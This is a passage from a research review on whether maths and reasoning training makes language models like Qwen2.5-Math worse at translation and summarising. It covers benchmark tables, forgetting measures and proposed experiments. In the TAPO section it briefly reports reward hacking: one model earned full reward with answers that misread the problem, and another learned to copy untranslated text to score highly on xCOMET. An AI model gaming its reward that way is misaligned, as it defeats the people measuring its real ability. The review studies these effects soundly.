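| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11.5% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 14.3% | 19.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 23.8% | 41.5% | 23.6% |

Training on any of the first three collections, which are mainly in English, lowered the Gaokao score. Training on the DeepSeekMath Corpus, which contains a good deal of Chinese, raised the scores on both Chinese tests. So a model can be trained on 150 billion tokens of mathematics and get worse at mathematics in a language that makes up little of the training text.

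Training on MathPile did the most damage. More than 85% of MathPile comes from arXiv, a repository of research papers, and training went through the whole collection about 17 times. The model then scored 2.8% on the Chinese-language Gaokao test, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to produce a valid answer in most cases. Its score also fell on MMLU-STEM, which is in English, from 19.5% to 15.7%. So much repetition may have harmed the model in general, with the largest effect on its Chinese.

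This suggests that the language pair matters for Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeekMath. Both teams trained their models on English and Chinese mathematics, which may have protected translation between those two languages. The published recipes show no similar support for French, German or Swahili. Results from a small model on school maths are only indirect evidence about how a larger model translates news, but they are a reason to test more languages than English and Chinese.

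### What the Qwen2.5-Math developers tested

Yang and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Math base models on five sets of maths problems and on MMLU-STEM. They gave the chat versions more maths tests, but nothing further from mathematics than MMLU-STEM. They tested neither version on translation, summarisation, reading comprehension or general knowledge.

Their baseline is a problem too. The table of base models compares Qwen2.5-Math with Qwen2, an older general family, and omits Qwen2.5, the family from which the team built it. A difference between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5-Math combines the effect of maths training with everything that improved between the two generations. The earlier Qwen2-Math models allow a closer comparison, because the team built them from intermediate versions of Qwen2. These are the MMLU-STEM scores of the base models:

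| Size (weights) | Qwen2 | Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 44.8 | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| 7 billion | 67.6 | 65.7 | 67.8 |
| 72 billion | 79.9 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

After training on 700 billion tokens of maths, the smallest model gained 5.6 points, while the two larger ones lost 1.9 and 0.8. The losses are small, and the models did not start from exactly the versions in the table. Still, a maths model should do better on a test of science and maths questions, and two of the three did not. Among the chat versions, the general Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 84.4 on the same test, above Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct (79.9) and the newer Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct (80.8).

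The Qwen team could easily have added a translation comparison. The general Qwen2.5 report gives a translation score of 32.4 for the 7-billion-parameter base model, so they only needed to run Qwen2.5-Math-7B through the same test. The omission is understandable in a report about a specialised maths model, and it isn't evidence that the score fell.

### An independent test of the Qwen2.5-Math base model

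Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the developers had not done, but they used multiple-choice questions and maths problems rather than translations. They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which the Qwen team made from the same general model by continued pretraining on code. Including the code model helps to distinguish losses specific to maths training from those that come with any specialisation.

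Base models need help with the format of an answer, so the team put a few solved examples into each prompt. The examples usually included written reasoning before the answer, but on MMLU they contained only the answer, and the models had to choose a letter straight away. The team also limited the maths model to 4,096 tokens, the length of text its developers had trained it on, while other models had 32,768. That limit probably made little difference here, because a base model that imitates short worked examples seldom writes thousands of tokens.

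In the table below, "known" is the percentage of correct answers after correcting for guessing. "Forgotten" and "gained" are corrected forgetting and backward transfer, in percentage points.

| Category | Known by Qwen2.5 | Known by Qwen2.5-Math | Known by Qwen2.5-Coder | Forgotten (Math) | Gained (Math) | Forgotten (Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 60.8 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
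| Culture | 64.8 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Logic | 52.5 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Knowledge | 58.4 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Language | 45.1 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Liberal arts | 74.2 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 20.0 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 47.3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Maths, free answer | 12.8 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Science and technology | 56.5 | 40.7 | 52.0 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
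| All | 60.4 | 50.1 | 57.6 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

The maths model forgot more than the code model in eight of the nine categories, and the two were almost level in the ninth, free-answer maths. Some forgetting seems to come with any heavy specialisation, and maths training added to it. The reason is unclear because the two training runs differed in length and mixture as well as subject. The size of the weight change doesn't identify the reason either. Harmon and colleagues measured the change in the code model at 87% of the size of the original weights, yet that model kept most of its earlier knowledge.

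Forgetting alone can be misleading, as the common-sense row shows. Qwen2.5-Math lost 13.6 points to forgetting there but gained 12.7, so its overall performance barely changed. Many of the answers that changed may simply vary from one run to the next. But in liberal arts, it lost 20.0 points to forgetting and gained only 1.6. Random variation changes answers in both directions, so a gap that wide must be a real fall in performance.

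The language category lies between these two. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points, the difference between 11.3 points of forgetting and 6.1 points of gains. The share of questions answered correctly without guessing fell further, from 45.1% to 36.3%. Accuracy fell less because the model guessed on more questions and some of those guesses were right. Qwen2.5-Math's share of correct answers without guessing was about a fifth lower than Qwen2.5's in this category, while the code model's was about 4% lower.

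### How close the language questions come to translation

Only one of the seven tests in Harmon and colleagues' language category involves translation. In that test, the BBH task on translation errors, a model sees a German sentence with a faulty English translation and has to identify the type of error, such as a wrong number or a missing phrase. The model needs to understand both sentences, but it doesn't have to write a translation.

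The other six tests are entirely in English. Four also come from BBH: choosing which of two sentences is sarcastic, working out whom a pronoun refers to, picking the funniest misspelling of a famous name, and recognising the natural order of adjectives. In Social IQa, the model answers questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. None of the seven tests requires a summary.

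The average for this category could therefore fall even if translation didn't get worse, or it could fall much less than translation did. The published tables give only the category average, so they don't show the score on the German task. However, the team released its results question by question, so anyone could look up that task without running a model. The task only tests spotting errors, but it is closer to translation than anything yet published about Qwen2.5-Math.

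The culture category is also narrower than its name suggests. It consists of two BBH tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film. The large loss there is weak evidence of whether the model could translate a cultural reference.

### Why the measured loss may be too large

The table shows Qwen2.5-Math doing worse than Qwen2.5 at mathematics, which is hard to believe of a model trained on a trillion tokens of the subject. On free-answer problems the score fell from 12.8% to 10.3%. The problems come from six collections, some of them very hard, which could explain a low average but not a fall. Yang and colleagues measured the same model at 55.4% on MATH, against 44.2% for the older Qwen2-7B. They put four solved examples in the prompt, while Harmon and colleagues took their prompts and scoring for these problems from another study. The model probably solved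 more problems than that scoring counted.

The ban on written reasoning is a likely cause of the lower scores on multiple-choice maths. Seven of the nine tests there come from MMLU, on which the models had to answer immediately. A model trained on worked solutions may depend on writing out its steps, so its score would drop more than a general model's when it can't. All the liberal arts questions and nearly all the science questions also come from MMLU, so the ban applies to two of the largest losses in the table. It could also help to explain why DeepSeekMath improved on MMLU while Qwen2.5-Math got worse, since Shao and colleagues let DeepSeekMath reason first.

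This can't be the whole explanation. With the same MMLU prompts, forgetting in liberal arts was 7.0 points for the code model and 20.0 for the maths model. The maths model also got worse on both the language and culture tests, which allowed written reasoning. But the prompt matters a great deal. When Harmon and colleagues tested the specialised base models without solved examples, they measured far more forgetting, much of it due to answers in the wrong format. The 8.8-point fall in language knowledge is best read as a drop in the model's performance under one kind of prompt.

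Larger models may also forget a smaller share of what they knew. The team tested Qwen2.5-Math only at 7 billion weights, but it tested Qwen2.5-Coder at four sizes. Dividing what each Coder model forgot by what its starting model knew gives about 13% at 3 billion weights, 13% at 7 billion, 11% at 14 billion and 9% at 32 billion. If maths training follows the same pattern, Qwen2.5-Math-72B lost a smaller share than the 7-billion model did, but this is a guess, and nobody has published the measurement.

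### The chat version did worse

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the chat version that most people would use, had much worse results. Harmon and colleagues compared it with the maths base model, so their forgetting figures cover only the later training stages, SFT and RL. Forgetting occurred in all nine categories and averaged 21.4 points. It exceeded gains in every category except the two for maths, where gains were larger.

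The team's results, set side by side, cover every stage of training from the general base model onward, with the general chat model for comparison. The figures are again percentages known, corrected for guessing.

| Category | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 60.8 | 76.9 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Culture | 64.8 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 9.0 |
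| Language | 45.1 | 41.4 | 36.3 | 20.9 |
| Liberal arts | 74.2 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 47.3 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Maths, free answer | 12.8 | 28.9 | 10.3 | 31.7 |

In the language category, the maths chat model scored 20.9%, about half the general chat model's 41.4%. The maths model's score fell from 45.1%, with 8.8 points lost in continued pretraining and 15.4 in the later stages. The general chat model fell only 3.7 points from the same starting score. These results clearly favour the general chat model for language work.

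These scores are less useful for judging how much knowledge the maths model has kept. Part of the fall may come from a change of prompt, because Harmon and colleagues gave the base models solved examples but gave the chat models only instructions. The instructions required a last line in an exact format, and the team attributes most of the maths chat model's failures to not following the prompt. The maths scores support that explanation. On multiple-choice maths, 46.5% of questions were counted as known for the maths chat model and 67.3% for the general chat model, which is very unlikely to reflect their real ability. Yang and colleagues measured the maths chat model at 71.9% on MMLU-STEM with five examples in the prompt. On science and technology questions, Harmon and colleagues counted 27.4% as known, which corresponds to about 46% answered correctly. The two tests cover different subjects,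 but probably not different enough to explain a gap of 26 points.

The length limit is a less likely cause. An answer that reached 4,096 tokens would have stopped before its last line and counted as wrong. That should happen most often on competition problems, which need the longest solutions, but the chat version improved most on those problems.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its reasoning model R1, avoided the collapse. In tests by Harmon and colleagues, it scored 33.7% in language, close to the maths base model's 36.3%, and 56.2% in liberal arts, up from 49.5%. The severe losses in Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct therefore came from its training after the base model or from how it responded to the prompt, and were not an inevitable result of starting from a maths model. The R1 version still scored lower in language than the general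 base model, which reached 45.1%.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would take little work because the main models are public. It could first reproduce the published translation score of 32.4 for Qwen2.5-7B to check the set-up. Running Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same sentences, example translations and scoring program would then give the first direct measurement of how maths training affects translation.

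For DeepSeekMath, researchers would need to test the general DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the code model made from it, and DeepSeekMath-Base. The code model's score would let them separate the effect of training on code from the effect of training on maths.

The usual precautions apply, such as a language detector beside COMET and a second run of the untrained model. Some further choices would make the results easier to interpret:

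- **Languages.** The test should include English and Chinese, but also pairs such as English and German or English and Swahili, because the maths data may have protected only the first two.
- **Prompts.** Each model should translate once with examples and once with only an instruction. A loss that appears only without examples would point to a problem with following the request.
- **Summaries.** News articles of a few hundred words would leave room for examples within 4,096 tokens.

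Qwen2.5-Math's 4,096-token limit needs a separate test. An English article of 3,000 words roughly fills it, leaving no room for a summary, so the model could fail on long documents even if it summarises short ones as well as before. If long and short articles were averaged together, it would be unclear whether a low score came from the token limit or from a loss of summarising ability.

Researchers would also need a control copy of the model, trained for equally long on ordinary text, to show that maths training caused any loss. Shao and colleagues used this kind of control to test whether training on code helps with later maths training. They trained one copy of their small model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then trained both on maths. The copy trained on code did slightly better on GSM8K, scoring 21.9% against 19.1%.

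The same method would work here with a modest amount of computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model of 1.3 billion weights needs roughly $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations for 150 billion tokens. A modern graphics processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 800 hours for each copy. Repeating the full Qwen2.5-Math run at 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens would take nearly 30,000 hours. The small version would show whether maths text harms translation more than the same amount of ordinary text does, though it would not give the exact loss in Qwen2.5-Math.

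## Does reasoning training make models worse at translation?

Reasoning training can make models worse at translation, though the effect varies with the model, the language and the type of training. In a test of two small models before and after RL on maths problems, one translated slightly better afterwards, while the other got better or worse depending on the prompt used in training. Maths training more clearly harmed a related skill, writing long solutions in languages other than English. Tests with thinking mode on and off measure whether a chain of thought helps with translation, which is a separate question.

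### Solving maths in other languages

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces, which are long worked answers about maths, code and science. They then tested both models on 500 competition problems machine-translated into nine languages. In one setting, the models read each problem in the foreign language and reasoned in English. In the other, they had to reason in the foreign language too. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

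| Language of the problem | Qwen2.5, reasoning in English | Qwen2.5-Math, reasoning in English | Qwen2.5, reasoning in that language | Qwen2.5-Math, reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 89.6 | 91.4 | 76.2 | 39.8 |
| French | 89.6 | 90.6 | 67.2 | 21.2 |
| Japanese | 87.0 | 89.2 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| Afrikaans | 88.6 | 89.6 | 45.0 | 5.6 |
| Thai | 87.0 | 88.6 | 28.6 | 11.6 |
| Latvian | 82.2 | 81.8 | 19.4 | 6.4 |
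| Marathi | 74.8 | 76.0 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Telugu | 74.2 | 80.8 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 45.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 80.4 | 81.4 | 32.3 | 12.6 |

When the models reasoned in the foreign language, the maths model scored 46.0 points lower in French, 39.4 lower in Afrikaans and 36.4 lower in Chinese. The Chinese result is the most surprising, because Qwen2.5-Math was trained on a good deal of Chinese mathematics. When the models reasoned in English, the maths model did slightly better in most languages, though it scored 5.4 points lower in Swahili. The pattern was the same on harder competition problems, with an average gain of 5.6 points for reasoning in English and a loss of 4.3 for the other languages.

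None of this measures translation, but it suggests that translating into French is more at risk than translating from French into English. Translating from French requires understanding it, and the maths model still understood French problems well enough to solve them. Translating into French requires writing it, which is closer to what went wrong. The loss in translation would probably be much smaller, though, because a maths solution can run to thousands of tokens and one slip can spoil it, while a translated sentence offers far fewer chances to go wrong. For example, if the chance of a slip at each step of a 100-step solution rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the share of solutions without a slip falls from 61% to 22%. Earlier studies of short solutions found that the language of the reasoning mattered little, and Barua and colleagues report evidence that it matters so much here because the reasoning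 is longer.

The fine-tuning on English traces complicates the comparison, because Qwen2.5-Math may have written good Chinese solutions before that stage and then switched to reasoning in English more readily than the general model did.

In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from Qwen2.5-Math's developers, tested the two base models without this extra stage. They used maths and science questions in eleven languages, including English, and told the models to answer in the language of the question. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 12.00% for Qwen2.5 and 12.25% for Qwen2.5-Math. But Qwen2.5-Math answered in the wrong language 22.59% of the time, compared with 11.41% for Qwen2.5.

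The team scored only the final result, so a maths answer in the wrong language can still count as correct, but a translation in the wrong language is a complete failure. If the increase in wrong-language answers carried over to translation, roughly another one in nine sentences would be useless.

Wrong-language answers may well be less common in translation. Models trained mostly in English tend to drift into English unless the prompt prevents it. After RL on English problems alone, a chat version of Qwen2.5 answered in the wrong language 0.50% of the time when the prompt specified a language and 75.76% of the time when it didn't. Translation prompts always specify the target language, so they probably make this drift less likely. Some recorded errors may also be false alarms, since Barua and colleagues note that language detectors are inconsistent on short texts full of mathematical notation.

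### Translation before and after RL on maths

In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured translation directly. They used GRPO to train two chat models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on grade-school maths problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Each model trained on about 7,400 problems in each of five languages. Before and after training, the models translated maths problems from ten languages into English, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the translations from 0 to 100.

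The team trained one version of each model to solve problems directly in English, and another to translate each problem into English before solving it. Neither version's reward depended on translation quality. A third version also earned a reward for translation quality, measured with a variant of chrF.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| After RL, solving directly | 69.9 | 59.3 |
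| After RL, translating first | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| After RL, translating first, with a translation reward | 74.6 | 78.8 |

Qwen's gain from solving maths problems directly came from three languages it understood poorly, all of which were in its training data. Its score rose from 7.7 to 18.2 in Swahili, from 17.8 to 29.3 in Telugu and from 58.6 to 63.0 in Bengali. Its average across the other seven languages, which it already translated well, barely changed, from 84.3 to 84.1.

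Llama's translation got worse in all ten languages when it learned to solve problems directly, and it lost more than 10 points in German, French and Russian. Training in German did not prevent the loss there. The test may account for part of the loss, because the direct version's usual answers contain no translation and the team presumably had to request one with a separate prompt, while the original model already translated before solving. But Qwen went through the same change without an overall loss, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

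A reward for correct answers only weakly encourages a model to understand what it reads. In a preliminary run, the team trained Qwen on Swahili problems alone, and its accuracy in Swahili rose from 12.95% to 38.95%. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. The model wrote about bird cages, added two and one, and answered 3. An answer like this earns the full reward because the number is correct. For the same reason, the scores for reasoning in English in the study by Barua and colleagues may overstate how well the models understood the problems.

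Rewarding translation directly worked much better, but the choice of metric mattered. When the team used xCOMET, a relative of COMET, as the reward, Qwen learned to copy the foreign text unchanged, which could earn a high score. Gemini's rating of its translations then fell to 0 for Swahili and from 84.1 to 51.5 for German.

All these translations were into English. The experiment did not test translation from English into Swahili or French, which the same training is probably more likely to harm.

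### Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are a useful comparison for SFT because they share a base model. DeepSeek made the second by fine-tuning on 800,000 reasoning traces. Only the first received Qwen's general fine-tuning, and this difference contributes to any gap between them.

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 systems, including both models, on 3,000 sentences for each of 22 language pairs. The averages below come from their COMET scores.

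| Translation | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs without English | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| English into six languages | 0.797 | 0.793 |
| Czech, German, Russian and Chinese into English | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| Tamil into English | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| Khmer into English | 0.728 | 0.679 |

The reasoning model was clearly worse at translating from Tamil and Khmer, on both BLEU and chrF++. Elsewhere the averages were nearly equal. The comparison probably favours the reasoning model, because the chat model's output was messier. The team's automatic check found explanatory text in 7.2% of the chat model's answers and the wrong language in 4.1%, compared with 2.9% and 1.4% for the reasoning model. Such faults drastically lowered BLEU scores. For English into Polish, the chat model scored only 2.4 and the reasoning model 17.2.

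A small experiment by Yang and colleagues also found the largest declines in languages with relatively little text for a model to learn from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 English maths examples and tested it on maths in eleven languages before and after. Accuracy in English rose from 74.8% to 76.8%, but average accuracy in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fell from 27.4% to 22.1%. The share of answers in the wrong language rose from 0.18% to 4.40%.

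### Does thinking before translating help?

Turning on thinking mode made little difference to how well Alibaba's Qwen3 models translated. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, with thinking mode on and off. The models translated sentences from English into ten languages. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a widely used collection of parallel translations. The largest model's results for five of the languages are typical. Higher is better for BLEU, lower for MetricX.

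| Target language | BLEU, thinking on | BLEU, thinking off | MetricX, thinking on | MetricX, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 42.78 | 42.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Czech | 34.62 | 33.27 | 4.70 | 4.64 |
| Spanish | 31.84 | 32.18 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Lithuanian | 23.70 | 24.10 | 8.41 | 7.58 |
| Kazakh | 17.33 | 18.13 | 9.54 | 8.39 |

Across all model sizes, scores with and without thinking usually differed by less than 0.5 points on MetricX's 25-point scale, slightly in favour of not thinking. Most of the larger gaps came from the smallest model, whose Czech translations scored 22.9 with thinking and 13.6 without. The team reached the same conclusion after testing other sentence collections, translation into English, and prompts with example translations.

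Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) got a much more favourable result in *M-GATE*. They work for the language-services company RWS and tested 53 models, many of them commercial, by round-trip translation. A model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages, then translates the result back in a fresh request. Three small language models compare the two English versions and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived, and the team rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1. On a sample of 300 round trips, the panel's average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists.

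Turning on reasoning raised the translation score in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05, or about a fifth of a point on the 1-to-5 scale. Several comparisons involve the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, so they are not independent, but such a uniform result is hard to attribute to chance.

M-GATE also contains a grammar test, in which models judge whether a sentence is correct. Professional linguists wrote the sentences and kept the ones that existing models misjudged. Reasoning helped most models on this test too, but it hurt a few badly. Grok 4.20's accuracy fell from 60% to 49%, about what guessing would give, and accuracy fell by similar amounts for Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. Burkert and colleagues ruled out unreadable answers as the cause. All three models translated better with reasoning on, so translation and proofreading may need different settings.

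### Why the thinking tests disagree

The choice of test sentences is one possible reason. Burkert and colleagues based their translation results on the 50 hardest of their 100 sentences, many of which depend on hints, irony or keeping track of who did what. A model might, for instance, translate "She dismissed his concerns" as "the concerns were dismissed". A chain of thought could plausibly help a model notice and keep such details, but this benefit would barely show in an average over more ordinary sentences.

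But smaller models did not gain much from reasoning, even on hard texts. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, tested 12 reasoning models on literary passages, ambiguous sentences, medical abstracts and expressions that need cultural adaptation. They limited how many tokens a model could use for thinking. For Qwen3 and the two Llama-based Cogito models, quality rose a little when the limit went from zero to about 100 tokens, then mostly stayed flat up to 2,000. For xAI's Grok-3-Mini, the average difference between high and low reasoning effort was less than 0.1 on a 100-point scale.

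The choice of languages doesn't explain the disagreement well either. M-GATE includes languages with very little text online, such as Fijian and Kinyarwanda, where a model has more room to improve. But thinking harmed Qwen3-32B's translations most in Kazakh and Lithuanian, the two languages the model translated worst.

The scoring could account for some of the apparent benefit from reasoning. A round trip uses the model to translate out of English and back again, so any benefit from reasoning can count twice. It can also reward translations that stay too close to the English, since these are easy to reverse even if they read badly. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge the old objection that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee a faithful translation in between. But they chose the 50 sentences that four strong models scored worst on, and at least two of those models were running with reasoning.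 This should, if anything, have made it harder for reasoning to look good.

Differences between the models seem the most likely explanation. Zebaze and colleagues got all of their main results from Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, which also make up half of the models that Li and colleagues tested, while M-GATE includes newer and much larger systems. A stronger model may make better use of its notes. Running Qwen3 on M-GATE's sentences, or the M-GATE models on FLORES-200, would help to settle this. Burkert and colleagues themselves cite Skorobogat and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning variants did not reliably do better on real multilingual tasks and sometimes did worse.

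### What kind of thinking helps

Making a model think for longer than it otherwise would seems to make its translations worse. Li and colleagues inserted the word "wait" when a model was about to stop thinking, which often added 100 to 200 tokens. They tested eight models under two token limits and scored the results with four metrics, and 55 of the 64 scores fell.

Thinking was more useful when the models had a draft to correct. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3 models revised translations they had produced without thinking. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, revising without thinking left quality about the same or lowered it, while 500 or 1,000 tokens of thinking clearly improved it. The model with 32 billion weights improved its drafts even without thinking.

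Zebaze and colleagues reached a compatible result by fine-tuning a small Gemma base model to translate from English into Xhosa. Some versions learned from sentence pairs alone, while others learned to first write an explanation of how to reach the translation, imitating a larger model. The pairs alone worked better than all six styles of explanation. But when the larger model's notes included attempts at the translation, the trained model beat the version trained on pairs alone by up to 3.5 BLEU points. The draft translations seem to have helped more than any reasoning about grammar or word choice.

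### When longer reasoning goes with better translation

Qian and Scherrer asked whether reasoning models improve most on the language pairs they reason longest about. They compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a separate model that answers without a long chain of thought. Across the 22 pairs, the correlation between the length of the reasoning and the gain in COMET score was 0.79. English into Tamil gained the most, rising from 0.672 to 0.776. On average, the thinking model scored higher when translating from English (0.841 against 0.808), while the two models were level when translating into English. The correlation was weaker for the 30-billion-parameter versions, at 0.57.

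For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one model with two modes, the correlation between reasoning length and translation quality was −0.98, but a single language pair probably produced this figure. Turning on reasoning lowered the COMET score for Arabic into Hebrew from 0.787 to 0.668, while no other pair changed by more than about 0.012. The share of outputs in the wrong language also rose, from 0.37% to 1.90% across all pairs. If the extra cases were concentrated in Arabic–Hebrew, they would make up about a third of that pair's sentences and could explain much of the drop.

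The correlation was close to zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and for Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from another developer. Even the strong correlation for Qwen doesn't show that longer reasoning improves a translation. Models tend to think longer on difficult pairs, which also leave more room for improvement, so thinking length and improvement would rise together even if the extra tokens had no effect. Li and colleagues controlled the amount of thinking directly and found little benefit beyond the first 100 tokens, which supports this explanation.

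### The price of thinking

In *The Price of Reasoning*, Jungo and An (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 to translate Swiss legal texts, whose German, French and Italian versions have equal authority. They used RL that rewarded high chrF scores. They turned thinking on or off separately in training and in use, then tested the models on about 18,100 passages. COMET scores here run from 0 to 100, and the cost is an estimate for translating the whole test set.

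| Model | Thinking in training | Thinking in use | COMET | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | no | no | 79.09 | 1.08 million | $0.07 |
| 4 billion weights | no | yes | 81.05 | 19.85 million | $0.86 |
| 4 billion weights | yes | no | 78.61 | 1.90 million | $0.10 |
| 4 billion weights | yes | yes | 82.05 | 8.08 million | $0.24 |
| 9 billion weights | no | no | 81.66 | 1.05 million | $0.09 |
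| 9 billion weights | no | yes | 82.32 | 20.67 million | $1.03 |
| 9 billion weights | yes | no | 80.80 | 2.00 million | $0.19 |
| 9 billion weights | yes | yes | 82.50 | 6.27 million | $0.28 |

Thinking during use helped in every case, unlike in most of the Qwen3 tests. These models are newer and were specially trained for the task, so their results don't contradict the Qwen3 results. The larger model benefited less, gaining 0.84 COMET points from thinking throughout while using about three times as much compute. Training with thinking mainly shortened the reasoning. When allowed to think, the 4-billion-parameter model used about 450 tokens per passage with this training and about 1,100 without it.

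At both sizes, the worst translations came from models that trained with thinking but translated without it. They scored below the models that had never used thinking, by 0.48 points at the smaller size and 0.86 at the larger. Models can apparently come to rely on their chain of thought even for translation. A low score without thinking may therefore reflect this reliance rather than a loss of French, so tests for lost translation ability should run a reasoning model both with and without thinking.

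## Does reasoning training make models worse at summarising?

Summaries by reasoning models tend to match human-written ones slightly less closely than summaries by similar non-reasoning models. Results on faithfulness conflict. DeepSeek-R1 added unsupported statements far more often than DeepSeek-V3 in one test, but GPT-5 was the most faithful summariser in a different study. All these tests compare finished models that differ in several ways, so they can't show how continued pretraining on maths affects summarising.

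### Summaries of conversations

*Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives: OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. R1 and V3 share a base model, but OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 and GPT-4o do. The models in each pair may also differ in general fine-tuning as well as in reasoning training.

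The models summarised 819 short messenger chats from SAMSum and 1,500 everyday spoken conversations from DialogSum. Both collections are in English and come with human-written summaries. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | SAMSum, BERTScore | DialogSum, ROUGE-1 | DialogSum, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 45.06 | 90.70 | 37.99 | 90.19 |
| GPT-4o | 47.01 | 91.18 | 40.76 | 90.92 |
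| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 43.90 | 90.45 | 37.59 | 90.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.21 | 91.13 | 41.51 | 90.92 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 43.58 | 90.52 | 36.11 | 89.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.88 | 90.79 | 39.17 | 90.62 |

The non-reasoning model scored higher in every comparison in the table, by 1.3 to 3.9 points on ROUGE-1. It also scored higher on almost every metric when the models summarised Chinese customer-service conversations and long English meetings.

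The prompts for SAMSum and DialogSum may have favoured the non-reasoning models. They contained ten and twenty sample summaries respectively, numbers Jin and colleagues chose by testing GPT-4o. But the reasoning models also did worse at summarising meetings, where the prompts contained no samples.

### Do length and style explain the gap?

Length explains only part of the gap on short conversations. R1's SAMSum summaries averaged 29.8 words and V3's 28.2, against 20.0 for the human ones. Even if none of R1's extra words matched the human summary, they would lower a ROUGE-1 score of 47.2 only to about 45.7, which is less than half of the difference between the two models. On DialogSum the two models wrote almost equally long summaries, and the gap was larger. QwQ wrote shorter summaries than Qwen2.5 in both collections and still scored lower. (These estimates assume that the scores are F1.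 Jin and colleagues print the formula for recall, which extra words can't lower at all.)

Length matters more for the meetings. QwQ's summaries averaged 312 words, Qwen2.5's 176 and the human ones 65. That difference is large enough to explain QwQ's whole deficit. But R1 wrote shorter meeting summaries than V3 (207 words against 225) and still had lower ROUGE scores.

Style probably contributes to the lower scores too. In all six comparisons on SAMSum and DialogSum, a larger share of the words in the reasoning model's summaries did not appear in the conversation. On SAMSum, the share was 70% for R1 and 66% for V3. Paraphrasing lowers ROUGE more than BERTScore, but the reasoning models scored lower on both.

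One example shows that ROUGE can give the less complete summary a higher score. In a chat, Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive and mentions trying to get to Circle Mall, and Pavel adds that nobody died. The human summary includes the street, the mall and the absence of deaths. V3's summary leaves out the mall, while R1's includes all three facts, along with who told whom and Katie's relief. R1's summary matches nine of the 15 words in the human summary and V3's matches seven, but R1's is twice as long as V3's, so its ROUGE-1 score is lower, at about 0.42 compared with 0.48. Jin and colleagues also mark the trip to the mall as a possible invention in R1's reasoning, although Oli mentions it in the chat.

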